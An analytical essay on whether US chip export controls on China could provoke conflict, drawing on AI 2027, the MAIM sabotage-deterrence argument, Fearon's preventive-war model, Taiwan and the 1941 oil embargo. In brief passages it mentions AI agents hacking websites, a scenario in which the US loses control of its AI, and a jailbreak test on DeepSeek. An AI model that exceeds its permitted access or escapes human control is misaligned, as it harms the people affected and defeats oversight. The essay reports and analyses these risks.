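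The rental rule of November 2026 offers a partial comparison. BIS again acted late, after Chinese companies had come to rely on rented chips, but by 4 December China had only threatened to retaliate. Most of the rule's effect is still to come, however, because foreign data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence for their existing Chinese customers. The truce runs out earlier, on 10 January, so China will have to decide whether to renew its suspensions before its laboratories lose the chips, while it can still offer rare earths in exchange for continued access.

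## What a later crisis could look like

The rare-earth dispute of October 2025 threatened car factories, and the two governments settled it within three weeks. A crisis over AI itself could be harder to settle if one government believed the other was about to gain a lasting military advantage. No such crisis has happened, so there is no evidence of how one would go, only invented scenarios and arguments about what each government would have reason to do.

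The second half of Anthropic's 2028 paper describes one scenario. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, describes another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that each country will restrain the other by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. A separate argument is that the chip controls affect China's reasons for attacking Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

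| Account | Kind | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's second scenario | Scenario | Evasion and copying bring China to near parity by 2028 | Chinese hackers and armed forces gain, and safety work suffers |
| AI 2027 | Scenario | AI starts to speed up AI research, and China steals the best American model | Cyberattacks, forces near Taiwan and pressure for strikes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Argument | One country approaches a decisive lead | Its rival sabotages the project, or the threat of sabotage holds both back |
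| Taiwan | Argument | Controls cut China off from TSMC's best chips | China has less to lose from a blockade or attack |

### Near parity in 2028

In Anthropic's second scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones by 2028. The scenario describes several gains for China rather than a single crisis. China's economy and armed forces adopt its slightly weaker models faster than their American counterparts adopt theirs. Chinese military hackers get into more of the infrastructure that Americans and others rely on, and could disrupt it. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap models in data centres around the world, particularly in poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

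Anthropic supports the military part with reports that the Chinese armed forces are buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also predicts that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". The purchases are evidence of interest, but the prediction is much less certain because armed forces usually need a long time to test new equipment and train people to use it.

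Anthropic also expects a close race to harm safety, because companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

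Those figures describe how Chinese models behave, but they do not show that close competition causes that behavior. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. With a lead of around six months, Anthropic still postponed training its next model, but President Trump rejected a slowdown partly because he thought China could overtake the US.

The scenario's weakest step is how China would get enough chips to run AI throughout a large economy and supply data centres abroad. In Anthropic's account, China would meet its own needs with licensed, smuggled and rented American chips, and export its older ones. But even with rented chips, Chinese companies had only about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They would need far more to use AI more widely than the Americans. Near parity in the models themselves is much easier to imagine, since testers measured a gap not far from that in 2026.

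### Stolen weights in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 begins with China short of compute. During 2026 China sends every new chip it makes or smuggles to one site. The site comes to hold millions of GPUs and 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, about as much as one leading American laboratory has. In 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then much of AI research. China falls behind in methods and steals the weights of OpenBrain's model.

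In *Introducing AI 2027*, the theft keeps China near parity and an arms race follows. AI passes the human level in mid-2027, and by early 2028 it is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything. The United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces near Taiwan. American officials consider strikes on Chinese data centres. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States races on and loses control of its AI. In the other, it slows down to make the AI safe and later reaches a deal with China.

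China has a reason to strike as well. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by one of the co-authors, imagines that the United States is on track to get superintelligence three months before China. If both governments know this, China may have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as attacking American data centres. In the essay's best case, the danger leads to a deal.

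In early 2026, the authors graded their forecasts for 2025. On the quantitative measures, they found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. If that pace held, the breakthrough they had forecast for mid-2027 would come 40 months after publication instead of 26, in about August 2028. But the grades cover little of the geopolitical part of the story, because the authors had set most of it after 2025.

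China held about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the scenario's 10 per cent is realistic for the whole country. It does not look realistic for one site, since even Huawei's data centre at Horinger is far smaller than the largest American one. Someone who copies a model by distillation remains some months behind, while someone who steals the weights has the model itself but still needs chips to run it.

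The weakest step in *AI 2027* is how quickly it assumes AI will improve. A three-month lead is worth a war only if AI improves so much in those three months that the leader can dictate terms. If automated research speeds up progress more gradually, China would have time to catch up or bargain, as it does now.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers would not let things go that far. They argue that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", because a rival that built superintelligence could dominate them, or could lose control of it and destroy them. Each would therefore disable the other's project before it succeeded. If both expect this, neither will attempt to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear strategy's mutual assured destruction.

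A government could escalate in steps:

- spying on the rival's laboratories;
- covert sabotage, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants;
- physical attacks on data centres;
- threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would normally be enough. Training runs often go wrong, so a saboteur could pass off the damage as an accident. They also think a government could not fully protect a project. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

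If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants may give China a reason to attack. They still favour measures against chip smuggling, though mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten with, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that rivals agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. But they also want laboratories to protect model weights from thieves, and much of that protection would keep out saboteurs too.

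A government also has to recognise a dangerous project in time. A data centre that serves customers can look the same from outside as one that trains a superintelligent model. China may also hide its progress, as Harithas warned. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site obeys agreed limits. They admit the idea is speculative.

Sabotage that looks like an accident avoids a diplomatic crisis, but a government that cannot tell accidents from attacks may blame its rival for an ordinary failure. Sabotage also usually destroys less than a nuclear weapon would. The laboratory keeps its researchers, its ideas and probably a copy of the weights, so it can start again. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that delay is enough, because they see the standoff as a way to gain time for verification and do not expect it to last for decades.

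Their weakest assumption is that both governments would agree on which projects justify an attack. Their historical examples don't settle whether such threats keep the peace. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964 without a war. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment machines, and no war followed at the time, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

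### Why a declining state might attack

The political scientist James Fearon set out the logic of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in each period. A would win a war today with probability p₁, but would win one from the next period onwards with a higher probability, p₂. The winner takes everything from then on. Fighting reduces B's payoff by c, and δ (between 0 and 1) is how much each side values the next period compared with this one.

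If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − δ) − c.

If B waits, the best offer A can make is to give it everything this period. After that, A is stronger and will demand as much as it can without making B fight. By waiting, then, B can expect at most

1 + δ × [(1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − δ) − c].

Fighting now is worth more to B when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The table takes δ = 0.9 and gives A a 50 per cent chance of winning today.

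| A's later chance of winning | Cost of war to B | B fights now | B waits | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 1 | 4.0 | 4.15 | Wait |
| 80 per cent | 1 | 4.0 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 80 per cent | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |

In the last row, war is so damaging that B would later give up everything to avoid it. B's future share cannot fall below zero, so the short formula no longer applies and the two payoffs have to be compared directly. B waits even though it expects to lose everything after this period.

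In the second row, neither side misunderstands the other. A would promise to be generous later, but B knows A will have no reason to keep that promise once A is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The pace of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance rose from 50 to 80 per cent at three percentage points a period, B would never prefer to attack, because A could make a large enough concession in each period.

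If the chip controls work, the United States leads in AI and China is behind. If that lead would give the United States a sudden and decisive military advantage, China would have a reason to act before the lead was secure. If the controls fail, China stays close and has less reason to act, but neither country can slow down without risking second place, even if both think their AI is becoming dangerous. Stricter controls therefore reduce the pressure to race but may increase the risk that China acts preemptively.

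So far the shift looks too small to justify a war. The rental rule of November 2026 might add about four months to the American lead, and there is little sign that a few months' lead in model capability would change who would win a war. Fearon's argument would apply much more strongly if AI were rapidly improving itself. The two dangers could then arise together, since even the three-month lead in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* might be decisive.

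The countries could also swap roles. If American officials thought China was about to overtake, they would have the motive to strike first.

### Taiwan and TSMC

When China could buy TSMC's best chips, an attack on Taiwan would have cut off China's own supply. The controls removed much of that deterrent. American companies still rely on TSMC's factories, so a blockade would now hurt the American AI industry more than the Chinese one. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that this makes the controls dangerous.

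A blockade would mainly stop the American lead in chips from growing. As a rough calculation, suppose American companies start with 20 million H100e and double their stock every year, while China starts with 1.9 million and adds half a million a year from its own factories. (These growth rates are for illustration.) After two years the American advantage would be about 28 to 1, or about 7 to 1 if a blockade stopped all new American chips on the first day. China would still be far behind, because American companies would keep the chips they had already installed.

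China could not count on using Taiwan's chip factories after an invasion. They depend on foreign engineers, chemicals and spare parts, and ASML would presumably stop servicing its machines. Chinese companies would also lose the many less advanced chips they still buy from Taiwan. New TSMC factories in Arizona will gradually make the United States less dependent on the island, so a blockade could achieve less later, which might make one more attractive now.

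The argument is weakest where it gives chips so much weight. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before AI mattered, and its decision would depend heavily on the military odds, the economic cost and Taiwanese politics. When Xi raised Taiwan with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he asked the United States to "avoid major disruptions" to relations, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. The article treats Taiwan as a political question and does not connect it with chips.

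All else equal, the controls probably slightly reduce what China would lose by attacking, but the claim that they make an attack likely is much harder to support.

### The oil embargo of 1941

People who fear that the controls could provoke a war often compare them with the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had enough in reserve for perhaps 18 months to two years. Its naval leaders argued that the fleet would get weaker if they waited. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies soon afterwards.

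This closely resembles Fearon's model, with Japan as the declining state. Every month without oil reduced Japan's chance of winning, and the American terms for lifting the embargo included giving up its conquests in China.

Chips differ from oil in ways that make such a deadline less likely. A navy has to keep replacing the oil it burns, while a GPU works for years. China's ships, factories and power stations can run without advanced AI chips, although those chips may become more important to its armed forces. Japan could hope to capture and use oil, but China could not expect to keep TSMC's factories running for long after seizing them. China also makes its own chips and can put pressure on the United States without fighting, as it did with rare earths. Most importantly, a war between China and the United States could become nuclear, so its losses might be closer to those in the last row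 of the table.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about how governments make such decisions. Some historians think Roosevelt meant to keep selling Japan a limited amount of oil, and that officials turned the asset freeze into a complete embargo by refusing to release the money to pay for it. Chinese officials may likewise see the rental rule as the work of one faction in Washington. If they cannot tell how far the restriction is meant to go, they may prepare for the worst.

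### Doubts that AI makes war more likely

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined six ways in which AI could cause a major war, and concluded in 2025 that it probably wouldn't. To start a preventive war, leaders would have to be confident that a large and lasting shift in power was coming, that the stronger rival would use its power against them, and that an attack would prevent the shift. All three are uncertain, and with AI, leaders would also have to trust forecasts on which experts disagree.

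Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even very capable AI would struggle to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. China has about 600 nuclear warheads. An American strike that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave six, enough to destroy several cities, and no president could test such a strike in advance. If an AI lead does not remove China's ability to retaliate, falling behind is much less dangerous for China.

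Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could remove a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making its opponent's missile defences far better. They present these as possibilities and give no dates. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how powerful AI will become, which evidence from present models can't resolve.

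War by mistake does not depend on such an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that repeated AI errors would cost lives until a catastrophe forced governments to reconsider. But he also said that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an error could start or escalate a war, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

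### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments began building channels for handling an AI crisis in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed on a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

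At the Washington summit later that month, the leaders agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold the next AI exchange in November. The two armed forces would also conclude "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing and handling crises. China's list of the results, published by People's Daily as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not define an incident.

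Christopher LaRoche argued for such a channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November, after OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites. He wrote that it was unclear how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by agents into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. The channel seems to have still been in planning at the end of November.

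| Measure | Agreed | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | May 2026 | First session held in September; leaders discussed AI again in November |
| AI incident channel | September 2026 | Announced; no public definition of an incident |
| Memorandum on military crises | September 2026 | A working group met on 2 and 3 November |
| Human control of major military action | November 2026, according to the US Treasury secretary | No written text or method of checking |

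The last of these came from the Shenzhen meeting. Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human involvement is enough. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would extend beyond nuclear weapons if both governments interpret it the same way.

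Military contacts between the US and China have a poor record in a crisis. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have made limited use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for regular talks before an emergency.

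A hotline is most useful when one side has misread an accident or an attack by somebody else. It helps much less with Fearon's commitment problem, in which one country understands the other's position and still prefers to fight. To address that problem, the two countries would need limits that each could verify, so that neither expected a sudden loss of power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

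The AI dialogue also depends partly on the trade truce, because it began in the trade consultations and Bessent leads the American side of both. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The truce expires on 10 January 2027. Beijing could suspend the AI talks over a chip dispute, as it suspended the hotline over Pelosi's visit.
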